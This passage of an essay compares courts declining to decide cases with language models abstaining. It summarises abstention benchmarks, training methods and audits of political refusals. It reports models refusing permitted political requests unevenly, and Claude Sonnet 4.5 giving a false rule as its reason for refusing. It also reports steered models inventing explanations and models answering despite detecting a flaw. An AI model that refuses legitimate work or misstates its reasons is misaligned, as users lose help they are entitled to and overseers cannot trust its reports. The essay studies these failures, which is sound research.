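| Ambiguous query | Customers who "might be interested" in buying shoes wholesale | Asks what would show such interest |
| Insufficient input | Buyers of certain instruments, without the exact products | Asks which products |
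| Missing capability | Customers by gender and age | Explains the limit and offers other filters |
| Misrouting | Frequent visitors who never bought anything | Sends it to another sub-agent |

In the misrouting example, the other sub-agent tags the frequent visitors and returns the request to the first, which uses the tag to build the list. A case under certification similarly goes out for a preliminary step and then comes back.

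To get training examples, Xie and colleagues had people label 1,202 requests, used those labels to refine the instructions for four judge models, and had the judges label 13,800 real interactions. They kept a label for abstention only if all four judges agreed. Training raised the share of requests that the sub-agents handled correctly from 68.5% to 78.9%, while describing the four reasons in the prompt without any training raised it only to 70.5%. Nearly all the gain from training came from the sub-agent that builds customer lists, where about 24% of requests called for abstention. The sub-agent that reports sales figures hardly changed, and fewer than 2% of its requests called for abstention.

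GPT-5 graded those results and had also helped to label the training data, so a separate test with human experts is stronger evidence. On 2,000 real requests from June 2026, the experts rated 84% of the new system's responses as successful, compared with 71.5% for the old one. They agreed with 93% of the new system's abstentions, but it abstained on only 70% of the requests where it should have. Preparing the training data and training the sub-agents cost $3,293. Having a single judge model check every request instead would cost about $90,000 a month for 10 million requests.

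### When nobody takes the question

A chatbot that tells someone to consult a lawyer they cannot afford in effect leaves them with no one to ask. Federal courts have the same problem when they refer questions of state law to state courts. A state court can decline a certified question, and no state requires it to explain why. The federal court then has to predict the state's law after all, months later. In one *Pullman* case, a federal court sent a telephone company to Mississippi's courts to find out what a state law meant, but Mississippi had no procedure for asking. The company got its answer only because the opposing city sued it for breaking the law.

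Under *Pullman*, the federal court keeps jurisdiction over the case, which guards against the question going unanswered. The judges who paused the chiropractors' suit kept the power to step in if anything prevented a prompt state ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court added that if a state court will not answer because a party has reserved its federal claims, the federal court must end the abstention. A hospital could similarly keep each X-ray on the system's open list until a radiologist has signed off on it, and send it to a second radiologist if the first has not read it within an hour.

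To avoid the wait, Douglas suggested that federal judges decide the point of state law themselves and let the parties come back if the state's highest court later reads the law differently. Similarly, when no radiologist is on duty at night, the hospital could issue the model's reading as provisional and have a radiologist check it in the morning. The model misreads 30% of children's X-rays, but a doctor who suspects a break could put on a splint whatever the model's reading, since a night in an unnecessary splint does little harm.

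## Training models to abstain

A rule about when to abstain is useful only if a model follows it, and language models often answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

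Part of the problem comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the text in a large collection of documents. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has rarely seen. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid these errors but be useless at predicting text.

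Developers train the model further after that, and could teach it to abstain on such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests on which models compete discourage this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Even the one-in-ten guess that a town library opened in 1908 earns an average of 0.1 points. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave some, but could still score "I don't know" below an answer containing invented facts.

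Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the test's instructions and to deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for an error. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, an error costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% it expects −0.2 and should abstain. The guess about the library now has an expected score of −2.6.

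This scoring applies Chow's rule to an exam, and it can also reverse the ranking of two models. The original model got 80 of 100 questions right, while the cautious version withheld 30 answers and got 63 right and 7 wrong. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the original model wins by 80 points to 63. At *t* = 0.75, the cautious version wins by 42 to 20. At *t* = 0.5, where an error loses 1 point, the original model wins by 60 to 56, because more than half of the withheld answers were right.

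The choice of *t* is therefore debatable, so Kalai and colleagues want tests to state it. The *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls this an "open rubric" and proposes checking whether a model abstains more when the stated penalty rises. It also recommends converting existing tests to open rubrics instead of adding new tests for hallucination (confident false answers), since leaderboards rarely include hallucination tests.

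The mathematics shows that guessing gets the best score, but not that scoring makes real models guess. Comparing models before and after particular kinds of training gives better evidence of whether it does.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test built by researchers at Meta, compares 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions are unanswerable for one of six reasons: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the model's information may be out of date, the answer depends on personal opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight.

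Scores ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made hardly any difference. Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about equally well. These scores may be generous, because caveats and partial answers counted as abstentions.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Surprisingly, the reasoning models' abstention was 24% lower on average. It was lower even in mathematics and science, where the extra training had improved accuracy. Letting one of the models reason at greater length raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. In a separate series of models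 saved at successive stages of training, abstention also dropped after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct outputs. These results fit Kalai's argument well, but two reasoning models are a small sample, and varying the reasoning effort of a third, OpenAI's o1, gave mixed results.

Access to a search engine has a similar effect. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025. Search raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but reduced their abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7%. A model that searches for the winner of the 2030 World Cup, for example, will find plenty of pages about football and can build an answer from them.

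In late 2026, small open models still answered about half of the unanswerable questions they were given. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) tested Qwen3 reasoning models on 744 questions, some of them from AbstentionBench. The versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters correctly abstained on 47% and 48% of the unanswerable questions. Adding a two-sentence instruction to abstain when necessary raised these rates to 75% and 79%, much as better prompts helped with Colorado's incomplete claims. The largest commercial models may do better, but GPT-5.6-sol's overconfidence suggests that greater ability has not removed the problem.

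### Models that detect the gap and answer anyway

A model may guess even when it has recognized the problem with a question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Li and Gu saw this in the models' written reasoning. In nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, Qwen3-4B's reasoning explicitly identified the missing premise or other flaw. In 43% of the cases where it identified the flaw, the model still made an assumption and gave an answer.

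Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. Before a model outputs its first word, it assigns a score to every possible first word. They subtracted the highest score for a word that begins an abstention from the highest score for any other word, so a positive result means the model is about to answer. Across ten models, the result was positive on 27% of unanswerable questions. They identified the components that most influenced this result, typically about 5% of the total. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards answering, while later ones pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly. A small add-on trained to read these components made the choice between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more accurate.

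If models already detect many unanswerable questions, training mainly has to teach them to abstain when they detect one, which is easier than teaching them to detect such questions.

### Supervised examples and Abstain-R1

The simplest method is supervised training. Developers collect questions the model should answer and questions it shouldn't, write a good output for each, and train the model to reproduce those outputs. For *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), a larger model wrote about 4,600 examples. For an unanswerable question, the target output was an abstention followed by a statement of what was missing.

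They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. About 30% of the questions were unanswerable. Each attempt received one of these rewards, plus a point if it followed the required format.

| Question | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
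| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", and correctly says what is missing | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", without a correct explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

The next table gives the results for several versions of the same model, which has 3 billion parameters.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and named the gap |
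|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Supervised examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Many more supervised examples | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Abstain-R1 abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which abstained on 52.2%. Liang and colleagues say that it did so while preserving performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the original model. But learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points relative to training the same model without unanswerable questions (last row). That row is also some of the best evidence for Kalai's argument, since a model rewarded only for answering almost stopped abstaining.

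Abstain-R1's rewards deal with missing facts but not with the risk of error. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, so the model scores better by guessing, however poor its chances. The question about the library is answerable even though the model doesn't know the answer, so these rewards would favour "1908" even more strongly than an ordinary exam does.

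### Training to fail gracefully

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model 1 for success, 0 for an error, and an amount *c* in between for a safe fallback, such as abstaining or undoing its changes to a database. This is Kalai's exam with a confidence target on a different scale. Multiplying Kalai's scores by 1 − *t* and adding *t* gives 1 for a correct answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for an error. A model should therefore attempt a task when its chance of success is above *c*. Nobody has to label the questions that are too hard, because the model's own failures reveal them.

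In practice, ordinary reinforcement learning with these rewards often produced a model that always fell back. Arora and colleagues showed this in a maze where a program could head for a distant goal or an easily reached safe square. With *c* at 0.3 or more, it soon went to the safe square every time. Early in training it seldom reached the goal, so the safe square brought a higher reward on average. As it tried for the goal less often, it had fewer successes to learn from, and the training signal shrank towards zero.

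Their solution is to maximise a different quantity,

(1 − *c*) × log(*P*(success)) + *c* × log(1 − *P*(error))

Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% counts for as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, so training keeps a strong incentive to recover rare successes. As a side effect, the model still guesses sometimes. In the simplest case, where it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one, a model trained with *c* = 0.8 would attempt a question it has a one-in-ten chance of getting right about 22% of the time. Under the original rewards, the best policy would be never to attempt it.

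Arora and colleagues trained one model at five levels of caution, each with its own wording in the prompt. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the share of problems a 4-billion-parameter model got wrong from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share it got right fell by only 3.1 points. The model made fewer errors because it abstained on nearly three-quarters of the problems, but at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong.

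A more cautious model can also succeed more often. In Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game, Arora and colleagues counted running out of turns without hitting a mine as a fallback. With *c* = 0.5, errors fell from 17% to 6% and wins rose from 67.4% to 77.4%. A model with no reward for surviving took more risks as its turns ran out.

### Training on a single example

Li and Gu used a four-step method to change when a model abstains, training it on a single question about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question omits the initial rate, so the price can't be calculated.

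1. The model answers the question 32 times without special instructions.
2. A frozen copy of the model receives the same question with the two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain.
3. At each word of the 32 answers, the researchers compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the possible next words.
4. They adjust the first copy to bring its probabilities closer to the frozen copy's, and repeat the process ten times.

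The model learns to behave as if the instruction were always there. For Qwen3-4B, correct abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. The 8-billion-parameter version showed nearly the same pattern. The smallest version, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained only about ten percentage points on unanswerable questions.

When Li and Gu restored the missing initial rate and trained on the complete question instead, abstention did not improve, so the gain depended on the missing fact. After training on the incomplete question, Qwen3-4B answered despite having identified a flaw in 4.5% of cases, down from 43%. Its internal activations, however, separated answerable from unanswerable questions about as well as before. The training therefore seems to have made the model more likely to abstain when it detects a flaw, without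 making it better at detecting flaws.

"One example is enough" needs some qualification. The researchers tried six other unanswerable questions, which all gave lower overall accuracy than the payphone question, and two gave almost no improvement. The method also can't help a model that doesn't follow an instruction to abstain, because the frozen copy would then produce no abstentions for the model to learn from.

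### Do abstention and refusal share a direction?

Abstention and refusal both end with the model declining, so training that changes one might change the other. Researchers can look for a connection in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. They average the activations over questions the model should decline, then subtract the average over similar questions it should answer. Adding the resulting "direction" to the activations during use should make the model decline more, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

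*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* computes three directions for Qwen3-4B, one each from ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests. The questions come in pairs that differ in one way. For example, one asks when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, and its partner omits the year, so it is unclear which film is meant. Each direction affected the other two kinds of declining as well as its own, so the three appear to have something in common.

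In November 2026 Lim and colleagues tested the implications for safety. In models from three families, they extracted the component shared by three kinds of unanswerable question (missing evidence, unsolvable problems and false premises). This abstention direction overlapped only partly with the direction for refusal. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), a model pushed along the abstention direction said there was no record of such a person, while the same model pushed along the refusal direction said it couldn't provide that information. But subtracting the abstention direction also made the models much more willing to comply with harmful requests. Removing the overlap with refusal from the abstention direction weakened this effect in two of the three models but didn't eliminate it in any.

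Li and Gu found no such damage. Their training changed Qwen3-4B in a way almost unrelated to refusal, and the model refused 98.4% of harmful requests afterwards, up from 93.8%. This is compatible with Lim's results, because Li and Gu trained a model to abstain more, whereas the harm in Lim's experiments came from making models abstain less. Retesting safety therefore matters most for developers who try to reduce over-abstention. Abstain-R1's penalty for abstaining on answerable questions also discourages abstention, and Liang and colleagues left safety outside the scope of their study.

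### Teaching the true reason

The experiments with directions also give reason to doubt models' explanations for abstaining. Lim and colleagues gave a model a passage saying that a computer network had installed a high-speed link in February 1999, and asked what the network installed that year. When they pushed the model towards abstention with each of the three directions in turn, it replied first that the passage didn't say, then that the question was too vague, and then that it seemed to be a trick question. All three explanations were plausible but false. The model abstained because the researchers had altered its activations.

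Models may explain their abstentions more truthfully when nobody has forced them to abstain. Still, a model can learn to abstain without learning to identify the reason. When Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning without supervised examples first, the model abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but correctly identified what information was missing in only 8.5%. With the examples, it did so in 55.1%. Developers therefore need to train and score the reason separately from the choice to abstain. They would also need examples of every reason they want the model to distinguish, including refusal. Otherwise, the model may say it lacks information when it is declining a political question because of a policy.

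Checking a model's explanation against a reference is only a partial test, because the model can learn which explanations usually go with which questions. A stronger test is to act on the explanation. If the explanation is that the payphone's initial rate is missing, the developers can supply the rate and see whether the model answers. If it still abstains, either the stated reason was false or the explanation left out another reason.

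### Over-abstention and new kinds of question

All of these methods can make a model decline too much. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, their model abstained on 36.2% of them, compared with 20.4% for the final version, Abstain-R1. The version that almost never abstained got 67.5% of answerable questions right, about ten points more than Abstain-R1. If the two are otherwise equally able, roughly half of Abstain-R1's abstentions on answerable questions replaced right answers, and the rest replaced wrong ones.

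Tests that count every abstention on an answerable question as a fault cannot separate needless abstentions from those where the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Li and Gu's models abstained on only about 3% of answerable questions, but longer training raised that rate on graduate-level science, where missing knowledge in the model can look like missing information in the question. A model may then give the wrong reason for abstaining but still be right not to guess.

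The gains carry over to other subjects. Li and Gu's payphone question nearly tripled abstention on unanswerable graduate-level science questions, to 72.5% for Qwen3-4B. Arora and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, then tested it on AbstentionBench, which includes questions about history, medicine and morality. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions it should and few of the others. Their model scored 0.677 at its most cautious setting, compared with 0.590 for a standard Qwen3 model of the same size. Abstain-R1's abstention rate rose by 59 points on the researchers' own test, but by only about ten on two unfamiliar tests.

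Training a model to abstain carries over more easily to a new subject than to a new reason for abstaining. The training questions in these studies lack a needed fact, contain a false premise or exceed the model's ability. None of the three methods teaches a model to decline a question that it could answer but someone else should decide, and Abstain-R1's rewards would deduct a point for declining.

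## Uneven and unexplained abstention

A court or model that can decline to decide may do so more readily for some people than for others. Because declining usually leaves things as they are, it can favour one side this way without ruling against the other.

### Bickel's passive virtues

Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor, defended declining to decide for tactical reasons in a 1961 article and a 1962 book. Unelected judges who strike down a law overrule representatives whom voters chose, and he thought judges could justify this only by acting on lasting principles. As Johnson (2023) explains in *The Active Vices*, Bickel also recognised that a judge who finds a law constitutional isn't formally endorsing it, but that much of the public takes the ruling as an endorsement. When a law is bad but constitutional, the Court therefore has no principled basis for striking it down, yet appears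 to many people to endorse it by upholding it.

Bickel's solution was for the Court to wait for a better moment to rule, which it could do by denying review or finding the dispute unripe. He accepted that the Justices would make these choices out of prudence rather than principle. Monaghan (2012), in *Avoiding Avoidance*, quotes Bickel's remark that this is where the Court is "most a political animal". Bickel reserved this freedom for the Supreme Court because he expected chaos if lower courts could turn away cases the same way.

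His hardest case concerned the marriage of Han Say Naim, who was Chinese, and Ruby Naim, who was white. They married in North Carolina in 1952 because Virginia, where they lived, banned marriages between white people and people of other races. When the marriage broke down, Ruby asked a Virginia court to annul it, and the judge declared it void under the ban. Virginia's highest court agreed, and Han appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court. A federal statute required the Justices to decide appeals of this kind.

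The appeal arrived in 1955, a year after the Court ruled against racial segregation in state schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Southern politicians were resisting that ruling, and Justice Frankfurter, for whom Bickel had once worked, feared that striking down the marriage ban would endanger *Brown*. But upholding the ban would have undermined the reasoning in *Brown*.

The Justices avoided the choice twice. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Naim v. Naim* (1955), they said that the record was inadequate on the couple's ties to Virginia and sent the case back. Virginia's highest court replied that the record was sufficient and reinstated its decision. The husband then asked the Justices to hear the case. They refused in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Naim v. Naim* (1956), a two-sentence order stating that Virginia's reply had left the case "devoid of a properly presented federal question". According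 to Oxford University Press, the vote was five to four, and one Justice allegedly said in private, "One bombshell at a time is enough". The Court struck down Virginia's ban in 1967, in *Loving v. Virginia*.

The Justices had explained their refusal to decide by pointing to a supposed gap. Virginia's judges in effect tested that explanation by dealing with the gap, and the Justices then found another reason to decline. A developer can test a model's explanation for declining in the same way.

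### Gunther's objection

Bickel approved of what the Court did in *Naim*. Gerald Gunther, another constitutional scholar, replied in 1964 that Bickel wanted "100% insistence on principle, 20% of the time". Gunther accepted the kind of avoidance in Brandeis's *Ashwander* rules, because a court that follows them either decides the case on a narrower ground or finds that it has no proper case to decide. But he denied that the rules gave the Court a general freedom to turn away cases that the law required it to hear.

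Avoidance of this kind also depends on misleading people. Seidman, in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, points out that the dismissal affected the Naims exactly as a ruling for Virginia would have. Only the public's view of it differed. The tactic could protect the Court's reputation for principle only if few people noticed, or if those who did believed the stated reasons. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books made the related point in 1966 that a court cannot easily tell a litigant that it is on his side but finds it expedient to keep its sympathy secret.

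The best defence of the Justices is that the stakes were unusually high. When they dismissed *Naim*, they could not count on the president or Congress to help desegregate the schools, and Seidman thinks that candour then could have been self-indulgent. But this defence depends on the prediction that a ruling for the husband would have wrecked desegregation. Nobody outside the Court could challenge that prediction, because the Justices never stated it. If they had said they were postponing the question for fear of the reaction, critics could have argued with them, though the admission might have encouraged the resistance they feared.

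Johnson adds that Bickel assumed judges would use their discretion only to stay out of politics, but they can also use it to intervene. In *Citizens United*, a 2010 case about political spending, the Justices told the parties to argue whether the Court should overrule two of its precedents, although the group that brought the case had already dropped its broad constitutional challenge. The resulting decision was one of the most divisive in decades.

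### Denials without reasons

The Justices now rarely need an excuse like those in *Naim* to avoid a case. Congress made nearly all of the Court's work discretionary in 1988, so a losing party usually has to petition for certiorari, the Court's permission to have a case heard. The Justices seldom explain a denial, and according to SCOTUSblog, they pick about seventy cases a year from thousands of petitions, without firm standards and largely in secret.

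A court that denies review without explanation at least cannot give a false reason. Lawyers also understand that the denial implies nothing about who was right. The losing party has normally had a ruling from at least one lower court, whereas someone whose chatbot replies "I can't help with that" has usually had no answer from anyone.

Nobody can check an unexplained denial for bias. When Kavanaugh explained why the doctors in the mifepristone case lacked standing, later plaintiffs learned what kind of injury they would have to show. Critics could also ask whether the Court demands as much from plaintiffs it agrees with. Explaining thousands of denials would take a great deal of the Court's time, which is the usual argument against it.

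Researchers would ideally compare the petitions the Court rejects with those it accepts, to see whether it avoids political cases or seeks them out. Johnson considers this effectively impossible, because there are too many petitions and many could depend on either a political or a technical question. Instead, he compared 75 divided decisions from the 2018 and 2019 terms with 56 written statements that Justices made on emergency applications. The ideological gap between Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kagan was 50% larger in the cases the Court had chosen to hear, and the gap between Roberts and Justice Breyer was 92% larger. Johnson takes this as evidence that the Court selects divisive questions. The evidence is fairly weak because he counted every Justice who did not sign a statement as voting against it, even though a Justice can agree without signing.

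### Who gets through the door

Justiciability rulings are easier to study because the Justices publish their votes and reasons. In *Activist Judicial Restraints*, Gentithes examined 58 decisions on standing and mootness from Roberts's appointment as chief justice in 2005 to the autumn of 2025. He labeled the outcomes as liberal or conservative using a public database, which he checked against his own reading of the cases. He also recorded whether each Justice voted to grant or deny access to the courts, and which side that vote helped.

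Among Justices appointed by Democratic presidents, 76.77% of votes to grant access helped a liberal cause. Among Republican appointees, 60.67% of votes to grant access helped a conservative cause, and 82.53% of votes to deny access preserved a conservative status quo. Gentithes concludes that Justices across the political spectrum bend the rules to suit their preferences, and that the most conservative Justices do so most.

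These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing who was asking for access. Suppose 70 of 100 plaintiffs want a liberal outcome. A Justice who let everyone in would cast 70% of those votes for liberal causes, and one who kept everyone out would preserve a conservative status quo 70% of the time. The real mix was close to this. The votes of Roberts, Thomas and Alito, who took part in all 58 cases, imply that the side asking for access wanted a liberal outcome in about 40 of them. The Democratic appointees' 76.77% is therefore only a little higher than a completely indifferent Justice would produce. The 82.53% for Republican appointees should likewise be compared with about 70%, not with 50%. (Gentithes does quote an earlier study's warning that denials often favour conservatives simply because of who sues.)

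A fairer measure is how often each group of Justices voted for access when each side asked for it. The study does not report this, but its tables contain enough information to estimate it.

| Justices appointed by | Voted for access when a liberal cause would benefit | Voted for access when a conservative cause would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Republican presidents | 15% | 57% |
| Democratic presidents | 55% | 44% |

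On this measure, the Republican appointees look more uneven than the headline figures suggest, and the Democratic appointees look less uneven. Of Justice Breyer's votes for access, 77% helped liberal causes, and Gentithes classes him as ideologically active based on that share. But Breyer voted for access at about the same rate whichever side it would help: in 20 of the 40 cases where it would help a liberal cause and 6 of the 11 where it would help a conservative one. For Justice Alito, the corresponding figures were 4 of 42 and 13 of 16.

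The mix of cases also explains most of the study's result for the Court as a whole. The Court reversed a liberal lower-court outcome in 53.45% of the cases and a conservative one in 17.24%, but it reviewed 42 liberal outcomes and only 16 conservative ones. It reversed 31 of the liberal outcomes (74%) and 10 of the conservative ones (63%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even the corrected figures for individual Justices do not prove bias. The liberal claims may have been weaker on average, for instance if more of them came from groups with a general objection to a policy. The Justices also chose most of these cases. Comparing judges on one kind of plaintiff reduces the problem of differences in the strength of claims. Gentithes cites a study of 33 environmental cases in which Republican judges voted to deny the plaintiffs standing 43.5% of the time, and Democratic judges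 11.1%. The two groups probably applied the rules differently, though we cannot tell from the figures which group applied them correctly.

Other research he cites found that from 2010 to 2019, liberal Justices favoured standing and conservative Justices opposed it. From 2020 to 2024, with a larger conservative majority in place, conservatives favoured it far more often and liberals became more cautious. The shift seems more likely to reflect a change in who was suing, and for what, than a simultaneous change in both groups' views of Article III.

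The political scientist Keith Whittington seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in 2014, when he found that the early Roberts Court struck down laws at historically low rates. Both findings can be true. When a court dismisses a challenge for lack of standing, the law stays in force, so the dismissal counts as restraint under Whittington's method, even if the same judges would have let a different plaintiff make the same argument. His figures also predate the four most recent appointments, and he warned that replacing Justice Kennedy might set off a new round of activity.

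### Which governments a model will criticise

Researchers can send a model the same request again with one name changed, whereas nobody can rerun a court case with a different plaintiff. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) did this with ten models in March 2026. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and one of the models was Meta's. Among other things, it asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them.

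The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The Board counted any failure to produce what it asked for as a refusal, including a limerick with no criticism in it. Refusal rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
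| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some of the explanations were untrue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer criticising President Erdoğan of Turkey. In one refusal it said it could not make such material about world leaders, and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It then produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. A user who asked only about Erdoğan would have had no reason to doubt that the rule existed.

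A model might legitimately treat Thailand differently from Britain, since someone who hands out a flyer against the Thai king could go to prison. But a warning would deal with that risk and still leave the choice to the user. The risk to users also doesn't explain the results for Taiwan, which protects political speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. It may have learned to be cautious about any subject that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, though the Board could not determine the cause. The unevenness could come from training data, safety training, a deliberate restriction or some combination.

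Equal refusal rates do not guarantee equal treatment. When the Board asked for opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. When they did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, often because of the danger to the protester. This advice may be sensible, but it also benefits governments that make protest dangerous.

### Which users get an answer

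A model can also decline for some users and not for others. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. The scripted users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk. They then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted an answer that took no position as a refusal.

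On abortion, Google's Gemma took no position with anyone, while OpenAI's GPT gave each user an opinion close to their own. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else. Its positions did not match those users' views, so it is unclear whether they were treated better or worse than liberals. An audit that averaged over all users would have found only that Claude rarely takes sides on abortion. All six systems agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so the ones that held back on abortion were capable of giving an opinion.

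Language can have a similar effect. Timoneda cites an earlier test in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when they were asked in Russian and 19% when they were asked in English. The Russian speakers least able to get independent news about Putin were therefore also the least likely to get an answer.

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 refused some groups of users more often than others. The model was given short biographies of imaginary users, who then asked for censored or illegal information. It was more likely to refuse users described as young, female or Asian American, and its refusal rate also varied with a user's favourite American football team. GPT-3.5 is now several generations out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows what to test for.

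### When a refusal counts as neutral

Anyone who measures a model's politics has to decide how to score a refusal. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared language models with members of the Swiss parliament on a policy questionnaire. A firm yes scores 100 and a firm no scores 0. When a model gave no usable answer, he filled in 50, the neutral midpoint.

Suppose a model gives a firm yes, scored as 100, to five left-wing proposals and refuses to answer on five others. Leaving out the refusals gives an average of 100, which makes the model look firmly left-wing. Counting each refusal as 50 gives an average of 75, which makes it look moderate. Either number could be wrong, because the refusals could conceal any views.

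The effect on Barmettler's measure of agreement is stranger. For a model's answer *a* and a politician's answer *p*, it is

100 × (1 − average of (*a* − *p*)² / 100²)

A refusal scored as 50 is at most 50 points from anyone's answer, so its squared distance is at most a quarter of the maximum (50²/100²). A model that refused every question would therefore score at least 75% agreement with every party in parliament, from the Social Democrats to the right-wing Swiss People's Party. To guard against this, Barmettler excluded models that refused too often. His main result, that the models cluster to the left of the average member of parliament, also held when he scored refusals with other values.

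Barmettler then had nine models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when given the short German summary of each proposal, so he left it out of the main comparison. This avoids counting refusals as moderate votes, but it means his finding that models vote like centrists applies only to models that are willing to vote. Some of the refusals may also be a result of the scoring. The prompt demanded a bare yes or no, and Barmettler counted any ambiguous or multi-paragraph answer as a refusal, even if it was a careful account of both sides.

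Tests of even-handedness have a related weakness, because a model that refused every request would treat both sides identically and help neither. Anthropic published one such test in November 2025, which pairs requests from opposite political sides and checks whether the model handles both equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Readers need to consider these scores together with the refusal rates, which Anthropic reported separately, just as they need to consider selective risk together with coverage. Timoneda points out another gap: developers' tests of this kind vary the wording of the request but not the identity of the user.

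### Unequal errors among the answers

Confidence thresholds can affect groups unequally even when nobody intends it. Suppose the labour agency's model learned from past wage claims that workers without timesheets usually lose. Farm workers who are paid by the box rarely have timesheets, so the model predicts with high confidence that their employers owe them nothing. The table shows what could happen to 100 claims when the agency introduces a threshold.

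| | Restaurant workers | Farm workers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Errors if the model answers every claim | 8 (10%) | 6 (30%) | 14 (14%) |
| Claims answered above the threshold | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Errors among those answers | 2 (3%) | 4 (40%) | 6 (9%) |

The threshold lowers the overall error rate from 14% to 9% but raises the rate for farm workers from 30% to 40%, an increase that an agency would miss if it looked only at the last column. The model abstains on the farm workers' claims that it treats as unusual, some of which it would have got right, and still answers the ones it is confidently wrong about. Farm workers are also less likely to get an answer.

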